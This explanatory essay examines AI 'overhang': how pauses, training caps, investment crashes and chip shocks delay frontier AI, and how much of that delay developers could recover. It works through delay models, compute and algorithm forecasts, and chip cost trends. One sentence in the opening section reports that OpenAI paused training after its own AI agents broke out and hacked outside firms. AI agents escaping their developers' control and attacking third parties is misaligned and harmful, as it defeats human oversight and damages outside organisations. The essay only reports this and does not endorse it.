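# Overhang and Catch-up After Interruptions to AI Progress

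## What an overhang is and how AI development can be interrupted

Frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at a given date, have improved because several inputs have grown together: chips, data centres, training methods, skilled people and money. An interruption is any period in which a pause, a ban, a financial crash or a supply shock stops or slows that development. Few interruptions would stop all the inputs. For example, if chips kept getting cheaper while a law banned training larger models, developers could build much more capable systems once the law was repealed. Writers on AI policy call this gap between what developers could build and what they have built an overhang. The size of the overhang and how fast developers can close it determine how long an interruption delays AI progress and whether progress afterwards is unusually fast.

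Proposals to deliberately interrupt AI development reached a wide public in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the labs continued training.

Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The day after publication, Nolan (2026) put the count above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that AI companies may be close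 to automating AI research and that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI paused model training the same summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was forced to do so because its own AI agents had broken out and hacked into outside firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown rather than just the option of one, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

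### What frontier training uses

Training a model means adjusting billions or more of its internal numbers until it predicts or acts well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, or the capacity to do it. It comes from specialised chips, mostly descended from graphics processors (GPUs) first sold for video games. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and doubles every seven months. Doubling every seven months would give less than two-hundredfold growth over that period, so either growth was faster at first or the two figures count different things. A cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and only five companies have been able to spend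 that much.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into a capable model: its design, the choice of data, the training procedure. A better algorithm gets the same result from less arithmetic, so researchers express its value as a multiplier. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a compute-equivalent gain of 2 means that a new method reaches the same training error with half the compute. Multiplying the two inputs gives a single measure:

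effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency

A run of 10^26 operations with methods four times as efficient as those of some reference year therefore counts as 4 × 10^26. The formula is a simplification, because the multiplier can depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI tested three improvements on a small model, all of which work at any scale, and found a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Advances that depend on scale can give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only with enough compute, so a developer under a compute limit may know of a better method and gain little from it.

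All this requires money and people with the practical knowledge to make a large training run work. The inputs also reinforce one another. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, lists several feedback loops: capable models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, help to generate useful data and may speed up the research itself. An interruption that stops one input can therefore slow the others, even if nobody restricts them.

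### Overhang and remaining delay

An overhang is the gap between what developers could build with the available inputs and what they have built, when something has held them back. A hardware overhang consists of existing chips and data centres that developers are not using for frontier training. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers know, or could find, but have not applied at the frontier. AI Impacts suggests measuring the gap in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a law caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and a leading company could do a 10^28 run soon after the law is repealed, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

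The most important measure in the end is the remaining delay, which is how many months later a given capability arrives than it would have without the interruption. Suppose a halt lasts two years, and a system able to do a particular job then appears nine months later than it otherwise would have. The remaining delay is nine months, and developers have recovered the other fifteen through catch-up, meaning progress faster than the old rate. A large overhang makes catch-up possible but doesn't guarantee it, since developers who have the chips must still get a training run to work.

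Older writing also uses "overhang" in senses that don't require an interruption. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined that computing power kept doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence proved very hard to find. Once someone found them, vast amounts of cheap computing power would already be available, and human-level AIs could copy themselves across it until they outnumbered people. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes a similar situation, in which new algorithms use existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

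A related sense of overhang comes from the difference between training a model and running it (inference). Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so the machines that trained a model can then run many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that they could run millions of copies of a language model with general human-level ability. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points to the hardware that becomes available when training ends. It rejects Altman's 2023 argument that overhang is a reason to build sooner.

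"Overhang" has so many meanings that people using the term often talk past each other. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports several answers from friends who were asked what the term meant, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it at each use. Its best candidate for a standard definition is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which is close to the gap that a restriction leaves behind. More than one kind of overhang can also occur at once. If chips piled up during a long halt on training, there would be more machines to run copies of the next model.

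### Kinds of interruption

Which kind of overhang builds up, if any, depends on what the interruption stops.

| Interruption | What it stops | What it leaves growing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Growth in the size of single runs | Chips, data centres, revenue, staff, and algorithm research below the cap |
| Halt to all capability research | Frontier training and the experiments behind it | Chips and data centres, so long as existing models earn money |
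| Halt that includes chip production | Frontier training, research and new chips | Little beyond general science and chip-making know-how |
| Investment crash | Funding, and through it construction and hiring | Published methods; chips improve more slowly |
| Supply shock | New chips or new data centres | Algorithms, and money that finds nothing to buy |

The 2023 letter belongs in the top row. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of compute, while other AI research and existing products would continue. Nearly every input would have kept growing, so this design is the most open to an overhang, though a six-month pause leaves little time for one to build.

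A halt to all capability research can leave hardware growth almost untouched. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on inference, that is, on serving customers with existing models. Companies would still earn revenue from their data centres, so they would still have reason to buy more chips. Stopping hardware growth as well would require a halt that also covers chip factories. The paper presents the pause as a stopgap before more flexible rules, and Plan A, by the same group, extends the idea to an international agreement.

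Nobody chooses crashes or supply shocks as policy, and nobody can schedule their end. Both have looked plausible lately. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, recalled that people in the industry feared a bubble and a collapse in demand in late 2025, but by April 2026 the frontier labs feared that they had bought too little compute. Second Thoughts lists a serious ban on data centres in the United States and conflict that disrupts chip manufacturing in Taiwan among the events that could change the present course. Such a shock would build up the reverse of a hardware overhang, because researchers would keep finding better methods but lack the machines to test them at full scale.

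Some measures hardly belong in the table. A ban on releasing new models that still allowed training would let companies keep learning how to build stronger ones. AI Impacts points out that policies that slow the spread of ideas or raise the price of compute slow progress without creating an overhang.

### The overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* states the worry plainly before going on to doubt it. Suppose that a policy banned all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years and then lapsed completely. Hardware would improve in the meantime. After the ban, developers could train with far more compute than before, and capabilities would shoot up until they met the old trend. Safety researchers would have had less time with the newest models, and society less time to get used to each level of ability before the next. The worry rests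 on four premises:

1. While something holds frontier development back, its inputs keep accumulating.
2. The restriction ends suddenly, by repeal, expiry or evasion.
3. Developers can put the accumulated inputs to use quickly.
4. The resulting burst of progress does more harm than steady progress would have done.

All four conditions have to hold, and each is open to dispute. For example, inputs might not keep accumulating at the same rate under a ban on AI progress, because the ban would remove some of the demand that pays for better hardware. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. How much demand is lost depends on the type of interruption in the table. A cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the customers in place.

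An interruption to AI development may not end suddenly. In its survey of other technologies, AI Impacts argues that governments find it easier to pass a regulation than to repeal one, that the coalition behind a temporary ban is still there when the ban comes up for renewal, and that some restrictions usually survive. For example, biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt. This reasoning applies better to statutes than to a voluntary pause with a built-in end date or a treaty that one party abandons. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts lists ways that even a law could end quickly: a sunset clause, a court ruling, or a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success frightens a government into reversing course. If a restriction is stable and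 nobody can evade it, the size of the overhang makes no difference.

How quickly a developer can use an overhang depends partly on experience, because a developer learns from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though AI Impacts does not claim to know how much better. For a rough comparison, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Second Thoughts describes the boom since then as tapping that unused potential. This has taken more than three years, with almost unlimited money, and is not finished. But the industry had to redirect factories and build data centres, whereas a company coming out of a pause might already have the right chips installed and running, and could move much faster.

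How harmful a burst is depends partly on values and partly on questions about research. AI Impacts compares two years' worth of progress spread over two years with a two-year pause followed by the same amount of progress all at once. It leans towards the first option, arguing that time is most useful to safety researchers when the models they can study are close to the dangerous ones. Someone who expects the pause to produce good regulation or advances in safety could reasonably prefer the second.

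### Four paths after an interruption

Take a halt from January 2028 to January 2030, and a capability that would otherwise have arrived in January 2032.

- Full delay: progress resumes at the old rate from the point where it stopped. The capability arrives in January 2034, and the remaining delay is 24 months.
- Partial catch-up: progress runs faster than the old rate for a while. The capability arrives at some date between January 2032 and January 2034.
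- Full catch-up: the capability arrives in January 2032, as if there had been no halt.
- Earlier arrival: it comes before January 2032, and the remaining delay is negative.

A capability due in 2029 comes late on every path, since nobody could build it during the halt. To catch up fully, developers would have to go from the 2028 level to the level due in 2032 in the two years after the restart. That is four years of progress in two, or twice the old rate on average.

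AI Impacts treats full delay and full catch-up as simplified models and places the truth somewhere between them, without claiming to know where. A halt would break the loops between progress, revenue and talent, which pushes the outcome towards delay. In its post on other technologies, the group goes further and thinks it more likely that AI would resume at a similar or slower rate. If the rate were slower, the delay would keep growing after the halt ended. The choice of model also matters to a single company, because a leader that pauses alone for six months loses six months of its lead if its progress merely resumes, but nothing lasting if it catches up fully.

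Earlier arrival is the hardest outcome for an interruption to produce, because the interruption would have to add effort, not just save it for later. This might happen if a scare about a foreign rival led a government to lift the restriction and fund a crash programme. It might also happen if a cap on training runs pushed researchers away from scaling and towards better algorithms. AI Impacts thought this second possibility unlikely, because research staff do not switch easily between the two kinds of work and it is hard to see why a lab that could have made much faster algorithmic progress would not have done so already.

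## How much of a pause is recovered: the arithmetic of delay

How much of a lost year developers can win back depends on what was driving progress before they stopped. They would lose little if progress came only from growing stocks of chips, since the chips would still be there afterwards, but they would lose the whole year if every model depended on lessons from the one before it. Economists and forecasters have recently written equations for the cases in between, and some of these give answers in months. The answers differ greatly depending on whether the interruption halts research while compute keeps growing, slows the growth of compute, or cuts compute outright.

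### Two simple models

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, describes two simple models, one leading to full delay and the other to full catch-up. In the catch-up model, AI progress follows an underlying curve that keeps rising while a lab pauses, and the lab rejoins the curve once it resumes.

One way to choose between the models is to ask how good the result would have been if someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute is most of what a lab needs, and a lab with enough chips could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been far worse, then much of GPT-4's quality came from the methods and experience of the following years, and a lab that spent such years idle would lack some of both. AI Impacts also asks whether a lab that wanted to do a run of 10^28 operations could do it soon and without wasting most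 of the compute. The group doubts that history offers a close parallel, which would be a technology with an input like training compute that grew steadily until something outside the field stopped it.

How much of a pause a lab can recover also depends on how well it can turn money into capability. At one extreme, it can turn any amount of money into compute and any amount of compute into capability. At the other, a training run much larger than any before it yields almost no extra capability. In that case, a lab that came out of a pause with a hundred times its old compute would have to scale up in steps, each of which would take time.

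Full catch-up also requires inputs to keep growing during the pause as fast as they would have without it. But a pause interrupts the feedback loops through which progress brings in money, researchers and data, so those inputs grow more slowly. One feedback loop slows progress instead, because frightening capabilities can discourage people from building more of them or push governments to step in. AI Impacts judges that, on balance, the loops speed up progress.

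### A halt while compute keeps growing

To turn these two extremes into a number of months, we have to specify how strongly the speed of research responds to compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), does this with a model of a single frontier lab. Gan built the model to find out whether a regulator can limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to progress.

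The lab's capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. Zero stands for the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and 1 for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues supposed, for the sake of example, that getting from one to the other would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan adopts their figure. The speed of progress at any moment is

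dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so x × K is research compute. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in research speed from a one percent rise in research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F. It rises tenfold from start to finish because the lab's own models speed up its research as they improve.

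Compute doubles every six months, close to the seven months that Second Thoughts gives for the world's AI computing capacity. The lab normally uses half of its compute for capability research. Over 18 months compute grows eightfold, which alone makes research 2.8 times as fast (the square root of eight). With the tenfold gain in productivity, research ends up 28 times as fast as at the start.

Growing compute gives a lab that starts late an advantage, which Gan expresses in what the paper calls the replay identity:

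x₀ × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ is the lab's usual research share, G is the monthly growth rate of compute, τ is how many months late the lab starts, and u is the number of months since it started. The right side is the research compute of a lab that started on time, and the left side is the research compute of the late lab, which has more total compute and so needs a smaller share of it to match. A lab that starts 12 months late has four times the compute, so it can follow the old path using one eighth of it instead of one half. It then reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late. This is full delay, but only because the lab chooses to limit its research compute. It can use the compute it saves to serve customers or do safety research.

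A lab without such a limit would go back to spending half its compute on capability research. At the restart, it would have four times as much research compute as it would have had at the same capability on the old schedule, and would progress twice as fast. The progress equation determines how much of the 12 months this recovers.

Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) shows that getting from F = 0 to F = 1 takes a fixed total of research capacity, (x × K)^ε, added up month by month. The benefit of better AI research assistants drops out of the comparison, since it is the same at each capability level with or without a pause. With Gan's numbers, research capacity doubles every 12 months, and the total built up by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. A pause that starts in month s and lasts d months loses an amount proportional to 2^((s+d)/12) − 2^(s/12), which the lab has to make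 up later. The new finishing month, T′, therefore satisfies

2^(T′/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^((s+d)/12) − 2^(s/12)

For a 12-month pause at month 0, the right side is 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83. Taking the base-2 logarithm and multiplying by 12 gives T′ = 23.2, so the lab finishes 5.2 months late and has recovered the other 6.8. If the same pause starts at month 12, the right side is 2.83 + 4 − 2 = 4.83, T′ is 27.3, and 9.3 months of delay remain. Gan reports the 5.2 months. The 9.3 and the other entries in this table are calculated from the paper's equation. The table gives the months of delay that remain at the final milestone.

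| Pause starts at | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Month 6 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 15.9 |
| Month 12 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 19.7 |

A lab recovers less of a later pause because it has less progress left to make at the higher speed. A 12-month pause leaves the lab with four times the compute and twice the speed at the restart, whenever it happens. After a pause at month 0, the lab can use its extra speed on all 18 months' worth of progress, but after a pause at month 12, only six months' worth is left.

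The delay never reaches zero, because the lab's extra speed comes entirely from being behind the old schedule. When it is 12 months behind, it has four times the compute it would have had at the same capability without the pause. Once it has cut the gap to six months, it has only twice the compute and moves about 1.4 times as fast as it would have on the old schedule. The lab also recovers a smaller share of a longer pause, because it can't finish before the pause ends, however much compute has accumulated. It can therefore never recover more than the time that was left on the old schedule when it stopped.

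A pause causes larger delays along the path than at its end. After a 12-month pause at month 0, the first improvements come almost a full year late. The halfway point of the capability scale, which the lab would have reached in month 15 at full speed, comes about six months late. This matters to a country with a rival, because the rival could overtake it at any capability level. Gan therefore counts the largest delay at any milestone as the lead that a pause uses up. For a 12-month pause that is 12 months, even though less than half of that delay remains at the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on pauses between countries, depends on the same growth of compute, which shortens the time a rival needs to catch up the longer both sides comply.

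How far to trust these figures depends mostly on Gan's assumption that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which the paper lists among its limits. A lab that can't improve its models may struggle to raise money for more chips, which would make the real delay longer than calculated. The model also assumes that the lab keeps all its staff and skills, which makes the calculated delay too short. Other omissions make it too long. In the model, nothing the lab learns during the pause adds to its capability, but Lifland and colleagues point out that if a pause reserved all compute for serving customers, people would keep making models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data for later use.

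### When the growth of compute slows

An investment crash or a chip shortage leaves research running but slows the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady exponential rate.

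The argument starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and is unrelated to Gan's F. In the second equation, E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ is how strongly experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and β is how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

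Whitfill and colleagues then work in growth rates. The first equation means that the horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithms, multiplied by the percentage gain in horizon from one percent more effective compute. The second means that if experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms settle into steady growth too, at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. At recent rates of growth this settling takes only months. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a lab's research compute, the result is

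growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant. That c stays constant follows from the record, since horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon. Compute counts twice in this model, once in the training runs and once in the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a developer who is short of chips can't make up for it with better methods.

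Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes several sizes built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 90.6 percent of the variation within the groups (the shared-slope R-squared), where 100 percent would mean perfectly straight and parallel lines.

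The lines did level off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same data, which leaves the biggest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, and the R-squared rose to 0.949. They don't regard this as decisive, because they tested only two model families, inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and still found signs of levelling off. The slope is about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by a little over a third.

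The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. On the old trend, AI agents would complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown they would do so in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because the easier ones arrive before growth slows. One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability would come only two years late, or seven if the levelling off in the test is real.

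This kind of slowdown has physical as well as financial causes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build the next expansion. Labs could hide the effect for a year or two by moving compute from other uses into training.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. When Whitfill and colleagues let researchers contribute to algorithms alongside experiments, using figures for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The bigger omission is AI labour. The model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster with no extra hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, that outcome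 depends on whether AI systems speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If they do, a chip shortage would delay capabilities much less than the 2025 forecast implies. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the assumption that only compute limits research is less plausible now than when Whitfill and colleagues made it.

Delays of four or seven years apply to a slowdown in compute growth and are poor estimates of the likely effect of a pause. In a slowdown, research continues with compute that grows more slowly, so no compute accumulates for later use, and the delay starts near zero and lengthens with every milestone. If research stops while compute keeps growing, compute does accumulate, so the delay is largest at the restart and then shrinks. If compute growth merely returned to its old rate after a slowdown, the equation implies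 that the horizon would also grow at its old rate and the delay would remain. The horizon would catch up only if compute grew faster than before until it was back on its old trend.

### When developers lose compute outright

A war over chip supplies, or a rule that moved most computing away from research, could reduce research compute rather than only slow its growth. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post based on the AI Futures Project's model, estimates the effect of a sudden tenfold cut in a company's research compute, including the compute for final training runs. In the median case, progress through the last stages towards superhuman AI would be about six times slower than if the company's compute had stayed constant, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8 times.

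The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because a cut affects only future spending. The company keeps its best model and can continue to train it and use it for research. Many earlier models of AI progress multiply all the compute ever spent on training by the efficiency of today's algorithms. Representing a cut by shrinking that total exaggerates the damage, because it is like making the company retrain from scratch. If the total is left alone, the model understates the damage, because every new algorithm improves all past training without any retraining. In the post's version, an algorithm improves only later training.

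Software research slows as well, though by less than ten times. Like the older models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, the post uses a law in which every improvement makes the next one harder to find. Let m be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β the rate at which improvements get harder. The post's equations then lead to

slowdown = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

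If improvements barely get harder (β near zero), the slowdown is m. If they get harder very quickly, software research contributes little, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. The wide interval comes mostly from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The post also assumes that a company never has to start a new model from scratch. In practice it sometimes would, and doing so with a tenth of the compute would take far longer, so the real slowdown is probably somewhat greater.

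After two years of a cut this size, a company moving at a sixth of the speed would have made four months' worth of progress and fallen 20 months behind one with steady compute. How much of that delay it could recover would depend on how soon it got its compute back.

### What the answer depends on

Gan's equation is simple enough that one can change its inputs one at a time and see which matter. The base case is again the 12-month pause at month 0, which leaves 5.2 months of delay at the end. The figures that follow are all calculated from the same equation.

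The length of the remaining delay depends most on how fast compute grows during the pause. If compute stays flat for the 12 months and then grows as before, all 12 months of delay remain, as in AI Impacts' model, where progress resumes at the old rate. If compute grows at half its usual rate during the pause, about 8.4 months remain. So a pause that scares off investors could delay progress much more than one that lets companies keep earning money from their existing models.

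The remaining delay also depends on the research elasticity, which Gan sets at one half as an illustration, not a measurement. An elasticity of 1 would leave 2.8 months of delay, and an elasticity of one quarter would leave 7.6. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives compute about a third of the weight in algorithm research and people the rest. If the elasticity were also one third, the delay would be 6.7 months.

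The distance to the milestone matters about as much. The faster AI would have developed without a pause, the more of the pause remains as delay. If getting from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes 9 months at full speed, 8.1 months of delay remain after the pause, compared with only 2.0 months if it takes 36. The forecasts Gan cites for this stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, with a long tail of much slower cases.

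The greatest uncertainty is how well research labour can replace compute once AI systems supply most of the labour. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast assume that it can't. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges that no good estimate exists and uses other industries for comparison. In American manufacturing, machines and workers replace each other only to a limited degree. If the same were true of AI research, unlimited AI labour with a fixed stock of chips could make software progress at most about six times as fast as it was in 2025.

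## Whether chips keep improving while frontier training is halted

Compute can keep growing during a pause partly because companies spend more on chips and partly because the chips' price-performance improves, meaning that each dollar buys more computing capacity. The overhang argument usually assumes that this improvement will continue. But a halt might take away the income that pays for the next generation of chips, because Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now earns nearly all its money from AI.

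### Why a dollar buys more computing each year

The oldest source of improvement is smaller transistors. A factory can fit more of them on the same piece of silicon, and each uses less energy. The number of operations a GPU performs per second has risen by about 20 percent a year, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Designing chips specifically for AI has added to this. Tensor cores, for example, are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Designers have also moved to shorter, less precise numbers, which need less circuitry and memory. Models still work with the rounded values.

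A chip with fast arithmetic sits idle if its data arrive late, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed at which AI chips read their memory doubles only about every four years. Developers split large models across many chips, so the connections between chips matter too. Nvidia now sells racks of linked processors, and Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that their useful output depends increasingly on networking, memory, power and cooling. Gains in these areas can exceed the gains in arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

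Making more chips also lowers the cost of each one, because the design costs the same whether a factory makes a thousand or a million. Engineers also find more faults to fix as production grows. Revenue from today's chips pays for the designers and factories that produce the next ones.

### Would a three-year pause make computing 64 times cheaper?

In an online debate about overhang, one commenter estimated that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, was about four times as good at running AI models as its predecessor, the 3090. If Nvidia released three more generations during the pause, each four times as good as the last, the gain would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

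The measured trend is far slower. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Over three years that compounds to 3.3 times, or between 2.5 and 4.6 times across the interval. At 49 percent a year, a 64-fold gain would take more than ten years. Even "Huang's law", which Epoch AI lists with a doubling time of 1.08 years, would give only about a sevenfold gain in three years, and that gain is in chip speed regardless of price.

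The estimate was wrong partly because Nvidia has usually taken about two years to release a new generation of gaming cards. It also left out the higher price of better chips. Nvidia's GB300, a data-centre chip that began selling in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. That gain took nine years and is little more than half of what the commenter expected in three.

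Epoch AI's figure relies on the peak performance in chipmakers' specifications, which real workloads don't reach. It also measures performance as the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. A developer who can train with shorter numbers therefore gains more than 49 percent a year.

Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. During a one-year pause, performance per dollar might therefore barely rise or might double, depending on when the pause fell.

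The commenter then multiplied the 64 by another 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for rising budgets to get about 32,000. Replacing the first 64 with 3.3 lowers the product to about 1,700. That would still be an enormous jump, but nearly all of it comes from algorithms and budgets, and a halt could slow both.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

People who expect a large hardware overhang often conflate several quantities that grow at very different rates. The growth rates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the last column compounds them.

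| Quantity | Recent growth per year | After three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 4.9× |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5× | 16× |
| World stock of AI computing power (2025) | 3× | 27× |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 43× |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 125× |

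The figures are fairly consistent with each other. Multiplying the 1.7-fold growth in spending by the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance gives 2.5, the growth in new computing power sold. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in training spending by the same gain gives 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The lab in Gan's model, whose compute doubles every six months, would have 64 times as much after three years, but most of the increase would have to come from a bigger budget.

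The remaining delay therefore depends heavily on budgets. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start leaves 5.2 months of delay if compute quadruples during the pause. If the lab instead rents its compute on a fixed budget for that year, and rents fall as fast as chips improve, its compute grows by only 49 percent and the model leaves 9.8 months of delay. Rents don't always fall with chip prices, though. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year because supply was tight.

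### Improvement with time and improvement with output

Economists have two standard ways to describe how a technology gets cheaper, and they give different answers if sales fall. One goes back to Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. As a general rule about costs, Moore's law means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who found in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. In symbols:

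Moore: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = b × X^(−w)

Here t is time, X is cumulative output, and a, b, m and w are constants, with m and w determining how fast cost falls. If Moore's rule is right, chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate regardless of how many are sold. A fall in sales slows the improvement if Wright's rule is right, because cumulative output takes longer to double.

It is hard to tell from past data whether Moore's law or Wright's rule is right. As long as cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, Wright's rule also produces a steady yearly fall in cost, so both fit equally well. Moore's law held through decades when the chip industry kept growing except for short slumps, so its record is weak evidence about what would happen during a long fall in demand.

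Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much the two rules' predictions would differ. If cumulative computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, then w is about 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by about 26 percent. The table applies this to a three-year halt, assuming that sales grew 2.5-fold a year until the halt began.

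| Sales of AI computing power during the halt | Gain per dollar if time drives progress | Gain per dollar if output drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| Stay at the level before the halt | 3.3× | 1.8× |
| Fall to half that level | 3.3× | 1.5× |
| Fall to a tenth of that level | 3.3× | 1.1× |

Under Wright's rule, progress slows sharply even if sales merely stop growing. But the last column probably overstates the slowdown, because it assumes that all progress comes from sales of AI chips. Sales of phones and other computers also fund the development of smaller transistors, and what factories learn from making those chips carries over to AI chips.

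### The argument that demand would fall

One argument against worrying about overhang uses much the same reasoning as Wright's rule. Frontier labs are important customers for chipmakers. If they could not train larger models, they would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would spend less on research, add fewer production lines and produce less. Investment in data centres would also fall, and fewer people would enter the field. A sudden jump after a pause is much easier to imagine if the pause holds back only one input than if it slows all of them.

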